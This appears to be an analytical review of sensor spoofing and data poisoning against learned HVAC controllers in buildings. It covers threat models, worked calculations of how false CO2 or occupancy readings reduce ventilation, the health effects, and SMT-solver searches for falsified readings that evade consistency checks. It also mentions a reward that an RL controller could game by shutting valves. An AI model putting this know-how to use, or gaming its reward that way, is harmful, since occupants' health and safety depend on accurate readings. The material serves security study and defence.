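# Sensor spoofing and data poisoning against AI-controlled buildings

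## How an AI-controlled building senses people and air, and where readings can be falsified

In an AI-controlled building, software that has learned from data makes some of the decisions about heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). It uses sensor readings of room temperature, carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air, signs that people are present, and the electricity that the equipment draws. Anyone who can falsify those readings can change how much heat or fresh air a room gets without touching a fan or a valve. Sensor spoofing makes a sensor report a false value by acting on the sensor or its surroundings. Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model or controller learns.

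Owners automate HVAC mainly to save energy. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) attributes roughly 30% of the world's final energy use to buildings, and HVAC is the largest part of that. A fixed-rate ventilation system supplies a half-empty room with as much air as a full one, and avoiding that waste requires sensors.

### From the room to the damper

A small box on the wall of an office meeting room might hold a temperature sensor and a CO2 sensor. When ten people come in and close the door, the CO2 concentration rises, and the sensor converts it into an electrical signal. A unit controller, a small computer that runs one piece of equipment, turns the signal into a number and compares it with a setpoint, the value it is set to maintain (1,000 parts per million of CO2, say). If the number is too high, the controller opens a damper, a movable plate in the duct that feeds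 the room. Pressure in the duct drops, and a separate control loop speeds up the main fan to restore it.

The unit controller also sends the reading over a network to the building management system (BMS), the computers and network that monitor and operate the building's heating, ventilation, cooling, lighting and other equipment. The BMS stores the reading, displays it to an operator and may send back a new setpoint. Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026) notes that a large building can have tens of thousands of data points, so nobody looks at most of them individually.

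Some of the air that reaches a room through its damper may be recirculated, so more air does not always mean more outdoor air. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reference a college building in Canada where one air-handling unit serves six classrooms and an office area. Three dampers at that unit set how much air leaves the building, how much enters and how much recirculates. Heating or cooling outdoor air takes energy, so operators have a reason to keep its share low. Where the BMS combines readings from several rooms to set that share, a false reading from one meeting room can also change how much outdoor air neighbouring rooms get.

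CO2 and temperature in a room change over minutes, and the system that Ali and colleagues built makes one decision every five minutes. An attacker therefore doesn't need split-second timing but must keep a reading false for a good while before the room changes much.

### What the readings measure

People breathe out CO2 at a fairly steady rate, which is why a cheap gas sensor can stand in for a headcount. The relation is a simple balance:

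V dC/dt = G − Q(C − C_out)

Here V is the volume of air in the room, C is the CO2 concentration in the room, t is time, G is the rate at which the occupants together emit CO2, Q is the flow of outdoor air into the room, and C_out is the outdoor CO2 concentration. V is in litres, G and Q are in litres per second, and the concentrations are fractions (1,000 ppm is 0.001). The left side is the change in the amount of CO2 in the room each second, and the right side is the CO2 that people add minus the CO2 that ventilation removes. The equation treats the room as a single well-mixed volume that exchanges air only with the outdoors.

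If the same people stay and the airflow holds steady, C eventually settles at C_out + G/Q. *Towards the Detection of Building Occupancy with Synthetic Environmental Data* (2020) uses a CO2 output of 0.24 litres a minute, or 0.004 a second, for a young adult standing at a desk. With 8 litres of outdoor air per second per person, the CO2 level settles 500 ppm above the outdoor level. Outdoor air averaged 426 ppm in 2024, so the room settles near 930 ppm. ASHRAE (2025), the professional society of heating and ventilation engineers, also associates 1,000 ppm with about 8 litres per second per person, and traces the popularity of that number to research on how people perceive body odour.

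Demand-controlled ventilation supplies outdoor air according to measured CO2 or occupancy instead of at a fixed rate. In CO2-based systems, the controller measures the CO2 concentration, C, and infers how much outdoor air the occupants need. ASHRAE describes the practice as long established, and some energy standards now require it.

In ordinary rooms, though, CO2 gives only a rough estimate of headcount. *Estimation of Human Occupancy in Enclosed Spaces Using CO2 Sensor Data* (2025) found a strong positive relation between the two, but in a classroom under controlled conditions. A single CO2 reading (C) cannot distinguish a rise in emissions (G) from a fall in ventilation (Q). Persily's *Background on the Application of Indoor CO2* explains that the emission rate also depends on sex, age, body mass and activity. *Accurate Estimation of Gaseous Strength using Transient Data* (2012) gave each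 simulated person a different metabolic rate and found that the error in the headcount never shrank to zero, however many samples the estimate used. *Robustness of point measurements of carbon dioxide concentration* (2023), which simulated a winter classroom, found that the estimated ventilation rate varied greatly with the sensor's position and changed by up to 70% when the assumed CO2 emission was varied over a plausible range.

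CO2 readings also lag behind changes in the room, by an amount that depends on V/Q, the room's volume divided by its outdoor airflow. A reading taken ten minutes into a meeting reflects conditions over the last hour or more. *Experimental Assessment of Demand-Controlled Ventilation Strategies for Energy Efficiency* (2025) reports tests in which researchers raised the CO2 in an empty office at the University of Coimbra and measured how long it took to fall. With a fan running, outdoor air replaced 0.59 of the room's volume each hour, and CO2 fell to 500 ppm in about four hours. With the fan off, outdoor air replaced only 0.18 of the volume each hour, and the same fall took more than sixteen hours.

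This imprecision helps an attacker because a moderately false CO2 reading can look like the result of a badly placed sensor or of unusually large or active occupants. There is also no single threshold for identifying a false reading. ASHRAE calculates that CO2 in a room meeting its ventilation standard could settle at about 1,000 ppm in an office and above 2,500 ppm in a conference room.

Temperature readings are mainly used to control heating and cooling, but people and their computers give off heat, so a room that warms faster than the weather explains is probably occupied. Passive infrared motion sensors detect moving warm bodies, but they can't count people and can miss those who sit still. Cameras with image-recognition software can count people. Radar detects movements as small as breathing and works in the dark. Wi-Fi equipment can estimate occupancy from the way bodies disturb the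 radio signal or from the number of connected devices, though a person with a phone and a laptop may count twice. The Coimbra researchers put a pair of infrared sensors at the door to count people in and out, and ran the fan at 20% of full power per person. Such a counter carries each mistake forward until it is reset, so one missed exit can leave the count one too high for the rest of the day.

Energy meters measure how much energy the building uses. They matter more in a learned system than in a conventional one, because the software's actions are often scored partly on the meter reading. Ali and colleagues could not calculate whether their controller was saving energy at one hotel while a meter there awaited repair.

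### What each controller does with a reading

A rule-based controller compares the reading with fixed thresholds. In one of the Coimbra tests, the fan switched on at full power above 1,000 ppm and off at 500 ppm. Another rule scaled the fan speed to the reading between those two values and used 60% less energy. Under an on-off rule, a false reading affects the fan only if it crosses a threshold, which switches the fan fully on or off.

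A proportional-integral (PI) controller acts on the error e, the difference between the reading and the setpoint. Its output is K_p e + K_i ∫e dt, where K_p and K_i are constants that an engineer tunes. The integral term keeps growing while any error remains, so the damper keeps moving until the reading equals the setpoint. This brings the room to the setpoint if the sensor is accurate, but if the sensor reads 200 ppm low and the fans have enough capacity, the same term holds the room 200 ppm above the setpoint indefinitely while the display shows the setpoint value.

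Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the building to make forecasts. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the controller plans a series of actions over the coming hours, carries out the first, takes new measurements and plans again. Each forecast starts from the current reading, so an error in that reading affects the whole plan. If engineers fitted the model to the building's records, older readings also shaped the model.

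A reinforcement learning (RL) controller learns by trial and reward which action to take for each set of readings. The same reading can serve as an input to the controller, help determine its reward, and become part of its training data. In the hotel system of Ali and colleagues, the controller takes in 21 quantities for each cooling unit, including temperatures, humidity and energy, and outputs a valve position. The next readings determine the reward, which combines a penalty for discomfort with a penalty for energy use above a target. The system then stores the readings, action and reward for further training. The designers left out any bonus for using less energy than the target, because the controller could have earned it by shutting the valve while the room grew uncomfortable. Under this reward, falsely high energy readings could penalise ordinary cooling and push the controller towards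 closed valves.

These controllers are usually layered. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish RL that tunes a conventional loop, RL that replaces the loop, RL combined with MPC, and RL that supplies the loop with setpoints. The best-known live trials, by Luo and colleagues (2022), used the last arrangement on the cooling plants of two commercial buildings. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a 2026 survey, the software took in about fifty observations and recommended setpoints, which the existing controllers tracked. The existing control sequence took over whenever the software had no safe action available. Savings were 13% at one site and 9% at the other. In this arrangement, a false reading can affect both layers, since the learned layer may compute a bad setpoint from it and the loop underneath may then adjust the equipment until the false reading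 matches that setpoint.

### How far learned control has reached real buildings

Research on learned and predictive control is mostly simulation. Khabbazi and colleagues found that only 4% of 2,892 relevant papers concerned field demonstrations, and concluded that industry had not widely adopted either MPC or RL. Of the 104 field papers they reviewed, they judged that 71% used test protocols that may give unreliable savings estimates. The rest showed average cost savings of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. Practical MPC tests have also been small and short. Saloux, Candanedo and colleagues (2025), in *From theory to practice*, found that most studies concerned buildings under 10,000 m² and that tests lasted 41 days on average. Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues, in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, write that almost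 all HVAC systems remain as they were decades ago. In a simulator, their RL controllers comfortably outperformed a fixed schedule.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more careful field trials, in which MPC and RL each ran for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Both controllers changed the thermostat setpoint based on two measurements, indoor temperature and heating power. MPC saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy and RL saved 20.9%, but the error margins were too wide for the difference to mean much. The occupants reported discomfort three times under RL. Before this trial, the published RL tests in homes that the researchers knew of totaled 43 days.

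Commercial use is ahead of published research, though most of the evidence comes from vendors and their customers. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (2025) reports that software from BrainBox AI, which the equipment maker Trane bought, controlled HVAC autonomously at three grocery warehouses and cut energy use by nearly 15%. Amazon planned to extend it to more than 30 sites. Trane Technologies (2026) announced an MPC system with a learned forecasting model that was still in early testing in August. Another vendor, R-Zero, sells software that uses occupancy readings to control a building through its existing BMS. Climate Control News reported in November 2026 that R-Zero had signed up 5.5 million square feet of building space in about three months.

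*As AI Stresses the Grid, R-Zero Looks to Reduce HVAC Use* (Russo, 2026) describes R-Zero's own study of a 521,000-square-foot children's hospital facility where ventilation had run at fixed levels. The company reported a 30% cut in HVAC energy, or 23,000 kilowatt-hours. Those figures imply a baseline of about 77,000 kilowatt-hours, far below what a hospital of that size would use in a year, so the result probably covers a small part of the building or a short period. The case is still relevant here because occupancy readings control ventilation in a building with vulnerable occupants.

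Controllers that keep learning from the building they run are rarer still. The hotel system of Ali and colleagues is a recent, well-documented example. Its forecasting model adjusts itself after every five-minute cycle. Its RL controller has run since September 2026 on 104 cooling units, but only in shadow: the software logs the controller's recommendations, and the BMS does not act on them. Poisoning of a self-training controller therefore concerns few buildings at present, but spoofed sensors and altered readings are a concern for any building with demand-controlled ventilation, however simple its software.

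### Four points of falsification

A sensor that works correctly can still give a misleading reading if the air or scene in front of it no longer represents the room. This can happen without an attack. ASHRAE warns that devices that remove CO2 from indoor air will disrupt CO2-based ventilation, because the controls assume that CO2 is proportional to the number of people. When the reading falls, the controls reduce ventilation, even though the people and everything else they give off are still there.

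Many CO2 sensors measure how much infrared light the gas absorbs and convert the result into a small electrical signal. Outside interference with the sensing element or the circuit can shift that signal, making the reading wrong even when the air is normal. Sensor spoofing includes both interfering with the electronics and manipulating the sensor's surroundings.

**The network or BMS.** In false data injection, the sensor produces a correct reading, but an attacker changes it afterwards in a device or on the network. Unlike spoofing, this scales because one compromised computer may handle the readings of hundreds of rooms.

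An attacker can corrupt the stored records, simulator or ready-made model used to train a controller. The controller may then behave badly long after the attack, even when its sensor readings are accurate.

Which protections help depends on where the reading is falsified. Encrypting and authenticating network traffic can stop an attacker from injecting false readings on the network, but it doesn't stop sensor spoofing, because a spoofed sensor is a genuine device that sends the false reading in a genuine message. A second sensor on the same wall is more likely to reveal interference with the first sensor's circuit than a change to the air, because altered air reaches both sensors.

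When a controller retrains on data from its own building, live readings become training data. The learner in the hotel system is designed to run at two each morning on a mixture of the day's records and older ones, so a reading falsified in the afternoon can be a training example that night. Ali and colleagues planned for faulty readings, but not for attackers. Their forecaster clips temperatures to a plausible range and caps how far any one cycle can move the model. They argue that the next genuine reading then pulls the model back, and they show it recovering from three isolated jumps of 3.3 to 5.1 °C within nine cycles at most. That correction would not come if someone kept a sensor slightly wrong for weeks, always within the plausible range.

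### Four attackers

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. Four attackers differ enough in these respects to be discussed separately.

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Staying time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Extortion, disruption, or a route into other systems | Little at first; more after studying stored BMS records | Network and BMS, and any training data stored there | Minutes to months, until discovery |
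| Insider or contractor | Grievance, money, or hiding poor work | Often detailed: setpoints, alarm limits, control sequences | Potentially all four points, much of it with permission | Months or years, or repeated visits |
| Person near the sensor | A warmer desk, a nuisance, or harm to the people in one room | Usually little beyond where the sensor is and how the room responds | Surroundings of one or a few sensors; their electronics with suitable equipment | Minutes to hours at a time |
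| Supplier of data or models | Flattering savings figures, sabotage, or none of its own if someone has compromised the supplier | The model and its training in depth; the particular building perhaps barely | Training data and software updates | As long as the model stays in use |

The mildest of these is a person near the sensor, such as an office worker who warms the thermostat to get more cooling. The categories also overlap. For example, an intruder with a contractor's stolen password has the contractor's access but not their understanding of the plant.

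An attack's plausibility depends mostly on what the attacker knows and how long they have access. An attack that requires the building's thermal model and simultaneous control of every temperature reading would take an insider, or an intruder who has spent weeks in the BMS. A visitor with ten minutes beside one sensor has neither, and can affect only the rooms that depend on that sensor. Suppliers have the widest reach. Trane's network included more than 68,000 connected buildings by May 2026, according to BetaKit's *Trane and BrainBox AI open Montréal lab to cut energy waste*. That count covers connected buildings of all kinds, and learned software may control only a fraction of them, but a corrupted model sent over such a network could reach many buildings on the same day.

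## What a false reading does to the air in a room and to the people in it

Suppose 25 people sit in a sealed 200 m³ classroom, each exhaling 0.005 litres of CO2 a second. Outdoor air contains 420 ppm of CO2, and the ventilation controller has a setpoint of 1,000 ppm. Holding the room at that level takes about 215 litres of outdoor air a second, or 8.6 litres per person.

If the sensor begins to read 300 ppm low, a PI controller holds the true level at 1,300 ppm. Outdoor air then enters at 142 litres per second, a third less than before.

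The same reasoning covers an error of any size. When a sensor reads b ppm too low, the fraction of the proper airflow that remains is

(C_set − C_out) / (C_set + b − C_out)

where C_set is the setpoint and C_out is the outdoor concentration. In the classroom this is 580/880, or 66%. The number of people, the CO2 each one exhales and the size of the room all cancel out. The setpoint does not, and a stricter one makes the same error more costly: at 800 ppm, a sensor reading 300 ppm low would remove 44% of the outdoor air.

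Ordinary faults can cause errors about half this large. Sartini, Morresi and colleagues (2026), in *Design and application of a controlled-environment calibration system for low-cost CO2 sensing*, compared a commercial sensor with a reference instrument and found a systematic bias of 154 ppm before correction. A sensor reading 154 ppm too low would cut the classroom's outdoor air by about a fifth.

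The example assumes that the air is perfectly mixed, the occupants' CO2 output is constant, outdoor air enters only through the ventilation system, and the fan and damper can deliver whatever flow the controller requests. Real rooms leak around doors and windows, so CO2 would rise somewhat less. With a lower output of 0.004 litres a second per person, both airflows would be a fifth smaller, but the loss would still be a third.

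A false report that the room is empty does more. Suppose the controller responds by cutting outdoor air to 21 litres a second, about a tenth of the proper flow. CO2 would eventually settle near 6,370 ppm, but that takes many hours. The level after time t is

C(t) = C_∞ − (C_∞ − C_0) e^(−Qt/V)

where C_0 is the starting level, C_∞ is the level at which the room would settle, Q is the outdoor airflow and V is the room's volume. Starting from 1,000 ppm, the room reaches about 2,690 ppm after one hour and 3,850 ppm after two. Many buildings enforce a minimum airflow, which would limit the rise.

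This second case is harder for the attacker when the controller uses both CO2 and occupancy and follows whichever requires more air. If only the occupancy count is false, CO2 climbs slightly above 1,000 ppm and the controller opens the damper again. If only the CO2 reading is false, the controller keeps supplying air because the count still shows 25 people. The attacker therefore has to falsify both, which is difficult for someone standing beside one sensor but adds little difficulty for an intruder in the BMS. A controller that closes the damper whenever the room appears empty, whatever the CO2 level, lacks this protection because a false occupancy count is enough to shut off the air.

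### When the reading is too high

A sensor that reads 300 ppm high makes the controller hold the true level at 700 ppm instead of 1,000 ppm. That takes 446 litres of outdoor air a second, about twice the proper flow. With an error of 580 ppm or more, even outdoor air would read at least 1,000 ppm, so the controller could never reach its setpoint and would run the ventilation at full capacity.

The occupants get fresher air, but the owner pays for more heating and fan power. Warming the extra 231 litres a second from 0 to 21 °C takes nearly 6 kW if the building has no heat recovery. In a fixed duct system, fan power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so doubling the flow can take eight times the power. If an intruder did this to fifty such rooms at once, the heating load would grow by almost 300 kW. A boiler or heat pump without that much spare capacity could not meet the load, and rooms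 with accurate sensors would get cold too.

Occupancy counts can also be falsified. *Experimental Assessment of Demand-Controlled Ventilation Strategies for Energy Efficiency* found that matching fan speed to the number of people used about 58% less energy than running the fan at full power whenever anyone was present, although occupancy differed between the two test days. The fan used 20% of full power per person, so adding five people to the count would have run it at full power and eliminated the saving.

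Extra outdoor air is harmful when it is smokier or hotter than the indoor air. Suppose wildfire smoke surrounds the building, and filters inside the classroom clean four room volumes of air an hour. With an accurate sensor, smoke in the room settles at about 49% of its level in the incoming air. With a sensor that reads 300 ppm too high, it settles at 67%, over a third more. A controller that follows only CO2 won't close the damper in response to smoke, because smoke barely changes the CO2 reading. In a heatwave, the same doubled flow may bring in more hot air than the cooling system can handle.

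### How much CO2 is too much

Regulators' limits for toxic CO2 exposure are several times higher than the classroom's setpoint. According to ASHRAE's *Position Document on Indoor Carbon Dioxide* (2025), the US workplace limit is 5,000 ppm averaged over an eight-hour shift, with a separate recommended limit of 30,000 ppm for 15 minutes. Operators of the space station and US submarines aim to keep CO2 no higher than 4,000 to 5,000 ppm to reduce headaches. According to the National Academies, people lose consciousness within five to ten minutes at about 100,000 ppm.

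The classroom falsely reported as empty would average about 4,700 ppm of carbon dioxide over eight hours, just under the US legal limit. Even with no outdoor air, 25 people would need more than eight hours to bring the room to 20,000 ppm, the level at which breathing deepens. Falsifying the readings in a room like this one therefore could not realistically cause acute poisoning.

Guideline values for ordinary buildings are much lower, typically around 1,000 ppm and in some countries up to 1,500. Japan has had a limit of 1,000 ppm since 1970 and tests thousands of buildings against it every year. A European standard sorts rooms by how far CO2 exceeds the outdoor level: up to 550 ppm for the best category, 800 ppm for normal expectations and 1,350 ppm for the next category down. The classroom is 580 ppm above outdoors with an accurate sensor, which meets normal expectations, but 880 ppm above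 with the false reading, which puts it in the category below.

These lower values indicate how well a room is ventilated. ASHRAE's ventilation standard had a limit of 1,000 ppm in 1989, but the society later removed it because people kept misreading it as a health threshold. In the nineteenth century, the chemist Max von Pettenkofer had proposed the same figure as the mark of a badly ventilated room. He argued that material from people's skin and lungs made stale air unpleasant, and that CO2 only indicated how much of it had built up.

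### Is the CO2 itself harmful?

When a false reading reduces outdoor air, the occupants breathe more of everything released in the room, including bioeffluents (the gases and odours that people give off) and vapours from furniture and cleaning products. In the classroom, the amount of CO2 above the outdoor level rises by 52%, and so would any pollutant that the room emits steadily and only ventilation removes. Researchers can test CO2 separately by adding the pure gas to a well-ventilated chamber, but the results disagree sharply.

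Satish, Mendell and colleagues (2012), in *Is CO2 an Indoor Pollutant?*, tested 22 people, mostly university students, for two and a half hours at each of three CO2 levels: 600, 1,000 and 2,500 ppm. Neither the participants nor the person running the test knew the level. The participants took the Strategic Management Simulation, in which people manage an unfolding scenario and software scores nine aspects of their decision-making. Average scores on seven of the nine were 11–23% lower at 1,000 ppm than at 600, and 44–94% lower at 2,500. The score for initiative fell from 20.1 at 600 ppm to 1.4 at 2,500. Satish and colleagues wrote that the largest effects almost defied credibility, though they thought people might suffer them in daily life without noticing.

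*Associations of Cognitive Function Scores with Carbon Dioxide, Ventilation, and Volatile Organic Compound Exposures* (Allen, MacNaughton and colleagues, 2015) reports scores on the same test for 24 professionals who spent six working days in a controlled office. With the outdoor air supply constant at about 19 litres a second per person, average scores were 15% lower at around 945 ppm than at around 550, and 50% lower at around 1,400. Across the whole experiment, each extra 400 ppm was associated with a 21% fall in scores. Taken at face value, this means the false reading in the classroom would lower its occupants' scores by about 16%. However, all participants experienced the same condition each day, so some other difference between the days could have contributed.

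Two later studies used the SMS on people chosen for demanding jobs. In *Acute Exposure to Low-to-Moderate Carbon Dioxide Levels and Submariner Decision Making* (2018), Rodeheffer, Chabal and colleagues randomly assigned 36 submariners to 600, 2,500 or 15,000 ppm of CO2 and found no significant difference on any of the nine measures. Each person experienced only one level, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but it is unlikely to have missed a drop as large as the one at 2,500 ppm in the 2012 experiment. *Submarine Indoor Air Quality and Crew Health*, a 2025 review, suggests that submariners may have adapted to CO2, or that other pollutants may have affected the earlier results.

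Scully, Basner and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of acute exposures to carbon dioxide on decision making and cognition*, tested 22 astronaut-like volunteers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, exposing each to CO2 at 600, 1,200, 2,500 and 5,000 ppm. Eight of the nine SMS scores fell at 1,200 ppm, in line with the earlier findings, but most were back at or above their starting level at 2,500 and 5,000 ppm. If CO2 were impairing these people, more of it should have impaired them further. Scully and colleagues suspect that differences between participants and unrecognised stresses explain why the studies disagree.

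Length of exposure doesn't settle whether carbon dioxide impairs thinking either. In *Cognition, Economic Decision-Making, and Physiological Response to Indoor Carbon Dioxide*, Flagner, Meissner and colleagues (2024) kept 20 office workers in an airtight chamber for eight hours at 900 ppm and, on another day, for eight hours at 3,000 ppm. They tested one person at a time and filtered other pollutants from the air. They found no significant effect on memory, attention, financial choices or the body's physical responses. In a larger but shorter experiment, Chen, at University College London, had 69 students spend 70 minutes at each of 600, 1,500 and 2,100 ppm. At the higher levels, their accuracy did not change in any of ten tests, and they were slightly faster in two.

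Of the 13 earlier pure-CO2 experiments that Chen lists, eight reported some harm and five none. This count overstates the case for harm, because three of the eight tested 15 students each at the same three concentrations, from 1,500 to 5,000 ppm. One of the five that found no harm exposed people to 20,000 ppm for four hours. The question is still open because experiments on mice and people have found signs of inflammation at 2,000 to 4,000 ppm. ASHRAE judges the evidence too inconsistent to justify changing ventilation standards. On balance, an extra 300 ppm of CO2 probably does little by itself to healthy adults.

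The experiment closest to an actual attack varied CO2 and ventilation separately. In *Effects of Exposure to Carbon Dioxide and Bioeffluents on Perceived Air Quality*, Zhang, Wargocki and colleagues (2017) had the same 25 people spend just over four hours in each of five conditions. Adding pure CO2 up to 3,000 ppm had no significant effect. When the researchers instead reduced the outdoor air until the occupants' breath brought CO2 to 3,000 ppm, people reported more headache, fatigue and sleepiness and added numbers more slowly. Du, Tandoc and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 experiments in *Indoor CO2 concentrations and cognitive function* and likewise found more consistent effects when researchers changed the ventilation than when they injected pure gas.

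The classroom falsely reported as empty would pass 3,000 ppm after about an hour and a quarter, so a long lesson or meeting could bring on these symptoms. The evidence of harm at 1,300 ppm is weak, and that level would not be unusual in a school. *Indoor air quality in naturally ventilated primary schools*, a review of 125 studies, found a median of 1,487 ppm across 2,444 classrooms. Levels in offices are usually lower. In a survey of 100 US offices that Satish and colleagues cite, only 5% of peak readings exceeded 1,000 ppm.

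### Airborne infection

Stale air can also carry more viruses and bacteria. The usual way to estimate the effect is the Wells–Riley equation:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

P is the chance that a susceptible person in the room becomes infected, I is the number of infectious people, p is the volume of air each person breathes per hour, t is the time in hours, and Q is the outdoor airflow in cubic metres per hour. The term q is the rate at which an infectious person releases "quanta". One quantum is the dose that gives a susceptible person a 63% chance of infection, so q combines how much of the pathogen someone releases with how infectious it is. Researchers usually estimate q from past outbreaks, and it can vary enormously between diseases and between people with the same disease.

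The table shows the equation's results for two hours in the classroom with one infectious person, assuming everyone breathes 0.5 m³ of air an hour. The values of q are illustrative.

| Sensor reading | Outdoor air (litres per second) | True CO2 (ppm) | Risk at 10 quanta an hour | Risk at 100 quanta an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 215 | 1,000 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 300 ppm low | 142 | 1,300 | 1.9% | 18% |
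| Room falsely empty | 21 | 3,850 after two hours | 4.7% | 38% |
| 300 ppm high | 446 | 700 | 0.6% | 6% |

The simple form of the equation assumes that the amount of pathogen in the air has already levelled off. In the room falsely read as empty, it is still building up, so the table uses the average level over the two hours. The simple form would have put the risks in that room at 12% and 73%.

When the risk of infection is small, it is inversely proportional to the outdoor airflow, Q, so losing a third of that air increases the risk by about half. The proportional increase is smaller when the infected person is very infectious, because most people in the room would have caught the disease anyway. At 1,000 quanta an hour, the same false reading raises the risk from 72% to 86%.

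Filters also weaken the link between outdoor air and infection. If they clean four room volumes an hour, as in the smoke example, a sensor reading 300 ppm low raises a small infection risk by about 20%, compared with 50% without filters. CO2 passes through those filters unchanged, so ASHRAE advises in a policy brief against treating it as a direct indicator of infection risk.

Some analyses nevertheless estimate infection risk from CO2 by calculating what share of the air in each breath someone else has already exhaled. That share is (C − C_out)/C_breath, where C is the CO2 level in the room, C_out is the level outdoors, and C_breath is the level in exhaled air, about 36,000 ppm in this example. The share is 1.6% when the sensor is accurate and 2.4% when it reads low. An operator using this method would calculate 1.6% in both cases, because the risk estimate uses the same false reading as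 the damper control.

Direct evidence that poor ventilation makes people ill is weaker than the equation's precision suggests. Allen and colleagues cite a survey of 435 classrooms in Washington and Idaho that found more student absence where CO2 was higher. But students also miss school for reasons other than illness, and poorly ventilated schools may differ from others in ways that affect attendance. ASHRAE accepts that less outdoor air could increase transmission but calls the ventilation rates recommended for limiting disease highly uncertain. A few experiments suggest that the COVID-19 virus survives longer in air with more CO2, which would add to the risk, but ASHRAE considers those results preliminary.

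During the pandemic, several organisations recommended switching off demand-controlled ventilation or lowering its setpoints. They were concerned that, even with accurate sensors, a few people in a large room would receive very little outdoor air. A false report of low occupancy creates the same shortage in a full room.

### Heat, cold and the people who cannot leave

A false temperature reading works the same way as a false CO2 reading. If a thermostat with a setpoint of 21 °C reads 4 °C high in winter, the heating holds the room at 17 °C. If it reads 4 °C low in summer, a room with a setpoint of 25 °C settles at 29 °C. But people feel temperature directly, unlike CO2, so office workers in a cold room complain, fetch a coat or go home, and a technician soon checks the thermostat.

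Frail people have fewer of these defences. Older people sweat less and may not feel thirsty when they need water, and some common medicines make it harder for the body to shed heat. Cold raises blood pressure and strains the heart. The 17 °C room is below the World Health Organization's recommended indoor minimum of 18 °C in cold seasons, and the organization recommends warmer rooms for old, very young or chronically ill people.

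An equipment failure in 2017 shows how dangerous a loss of cooling can be. That September, Hurricane Irma cut power to the air conditioning of a nursing home in Hollywood, Florida. Staff evacuated the building three days later, and the authorities attributed 12 deaths to the heat. A sensor error of a few degrees is much milder than losing all cooling in a Florida summer. But an attacker who used false readings to keep the cooling off could produce similar conditions if the staff trusted the display.

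Heat affects healthy people too. *Reduced cognitive function during a heat wave among residents of non-air-conditioned buildings* followed young adults in the summer of 2016 and found that those without air conditioning did worse on cognitive tests. The air-conditioned bedrooms had less ventilation and more CO2 at night, so keeping a room cool can also worsen its air quality.

The harms develop at different speeds. Headache and drowsiness from very stale air need an hour or more of badly reduced ventilation and probably fade once people leave. Infection also happens within hours, but the person falls ill days later, when nobody has reason to suspect a damper. Dangerous heat or cold usually takes longest, because walls and furniture store heat and the strain on the body accumulates over days. A brief falsification beside one sensor could therefore make a meeting unpleasant, but serious harm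 from temperature would usually need a false reading that lasts through several staff shifts.

Stale air builds up faster in crowded rooms. In a 200 m³ room with no outdoor air, CO2 rises by about 37 ppm a minute with 25 people and by 7 or 8 ppm with five. Classrooms, meeting rooms and waiting rooms are the most exposed to stale air, while hospital wards and care homes are the most exposed to heat and cold. The chamber experiments are a poor guide to the risk to patients, because Allen and colleagues excluded people with asthma, Flagner and colleagues excluded anyone with heart or breathing problems, and the submariners had passed a demanding selection for their job.

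## Formal searches for attacks that pass a building's own checks

The controller in the classroom example had nothing to compare its CO2 sensor with, but a building could check the sensor against other readings it already collects. If the door counter shows 25 people in a room and the damper is nearly shut, CO2 cannot hold steady at 1,000 ppm, so simple software can raise an alarm when the sensor reports that it does. To stay hidden, an attacker then has to falsify several readings so that they agree with one another. It is hard to guess how much harm an attacker could still do under that restriction.

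Some researchers write the whole problem as a set of constraints. These describe how the air in each room responds to people and airflow, how the controller chooses the airflow, which checks the building runs, which readings the attacker can change, and what counts as harm, such as a 5% rise in energy use. A program called a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then searches for false readings that meet every constraint at once. If such readings exist, the solver returns their values. If it shows that none exist, it has proved that this attacker cannot do this harm without raising an alarm, which trying attacks one at a time could never establish. The proof applies to the real building only as far as the constraints describe it accurately.

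### Moving people on paper

Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *BIoTA*, applied the method to a building that sets its airflow from headcounts, CO2 and temperature. Their model checks the readings every ten minutes. No zone may report more people than its capacity. The headcounts of all zones must add up to the number of people in the building, which a secure counter at the entrance records and the attacker cannot alter. Each new CO2 reading must also match a prediction from the last one:

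C_new = C_old + (Δt/V) × [N g − Q(C_old − C_supply)]

This is the CO2 balance given earlier, calculated in ten-minute steps (Δt). The people's CO2 output is now N g, the reported headcount times the CO2 each person emits, and C_supply replaces the outdoor level because the supplied air is partly recirculated. A similar equation relates temperature to the heat that people give off. A false headcount alone would fail to satisfy both equations at the next check, so the attacker also has to falsify the CO2 and temperature readings to match it. The attacker can then report people in a different zone from the one they are in, as long as the total headcount stays the same.

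The headcounts came from a real office where Liu, Francis and colleagues had put depth-sensing cameras over five doorways and recorded more than 90,000 entries and exits in nine months (*COD*, 2017). Haque and colleagues analysed a year of headcounts, filling the gaps with generated data, and used their model to calculate the airflow, CO2 and energy use.

In one example, the attacker wants to raise energy use by 5%. The solver's attack falsely reports 17 people from a zone called Warhol as being at the entrances, where the model assumes that each person gives off 17% more heat. The entrances get 56% more air than they need, and Warhol gets about a thirteenth of its proper supply. Energy use rises by 3.2%, from 79.69 to 82.23 kWh. A second solution, using Warhol and a laboratory, adds 3.47 kWh, or 4.4%, so neither reaches the 5% goal. The stated costs of 3 and 4 cents for ten minutes are correct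 only if the energy figures are rates in kilowatts, which would not change the percentages.

The other example matters more for the occupants. The attacker wants to raise CO2 by 25% in the laboratory, where there are 26 people. False occupancy readings make 20 of them appear to be at the entrances. The paper's text says the 20 are moved from Warhol, but its table of readings moves them from the laboratory, and only the table fits the result. The controller then supplies the laboratory with air for six people, and CO2 there rises from 1,000 to 1,283 ppm. The false readings put 50 people at the entrances, exactly their capacity. Total energy use falls slightly, so an operator watching the energy bill would see nothing alarming.

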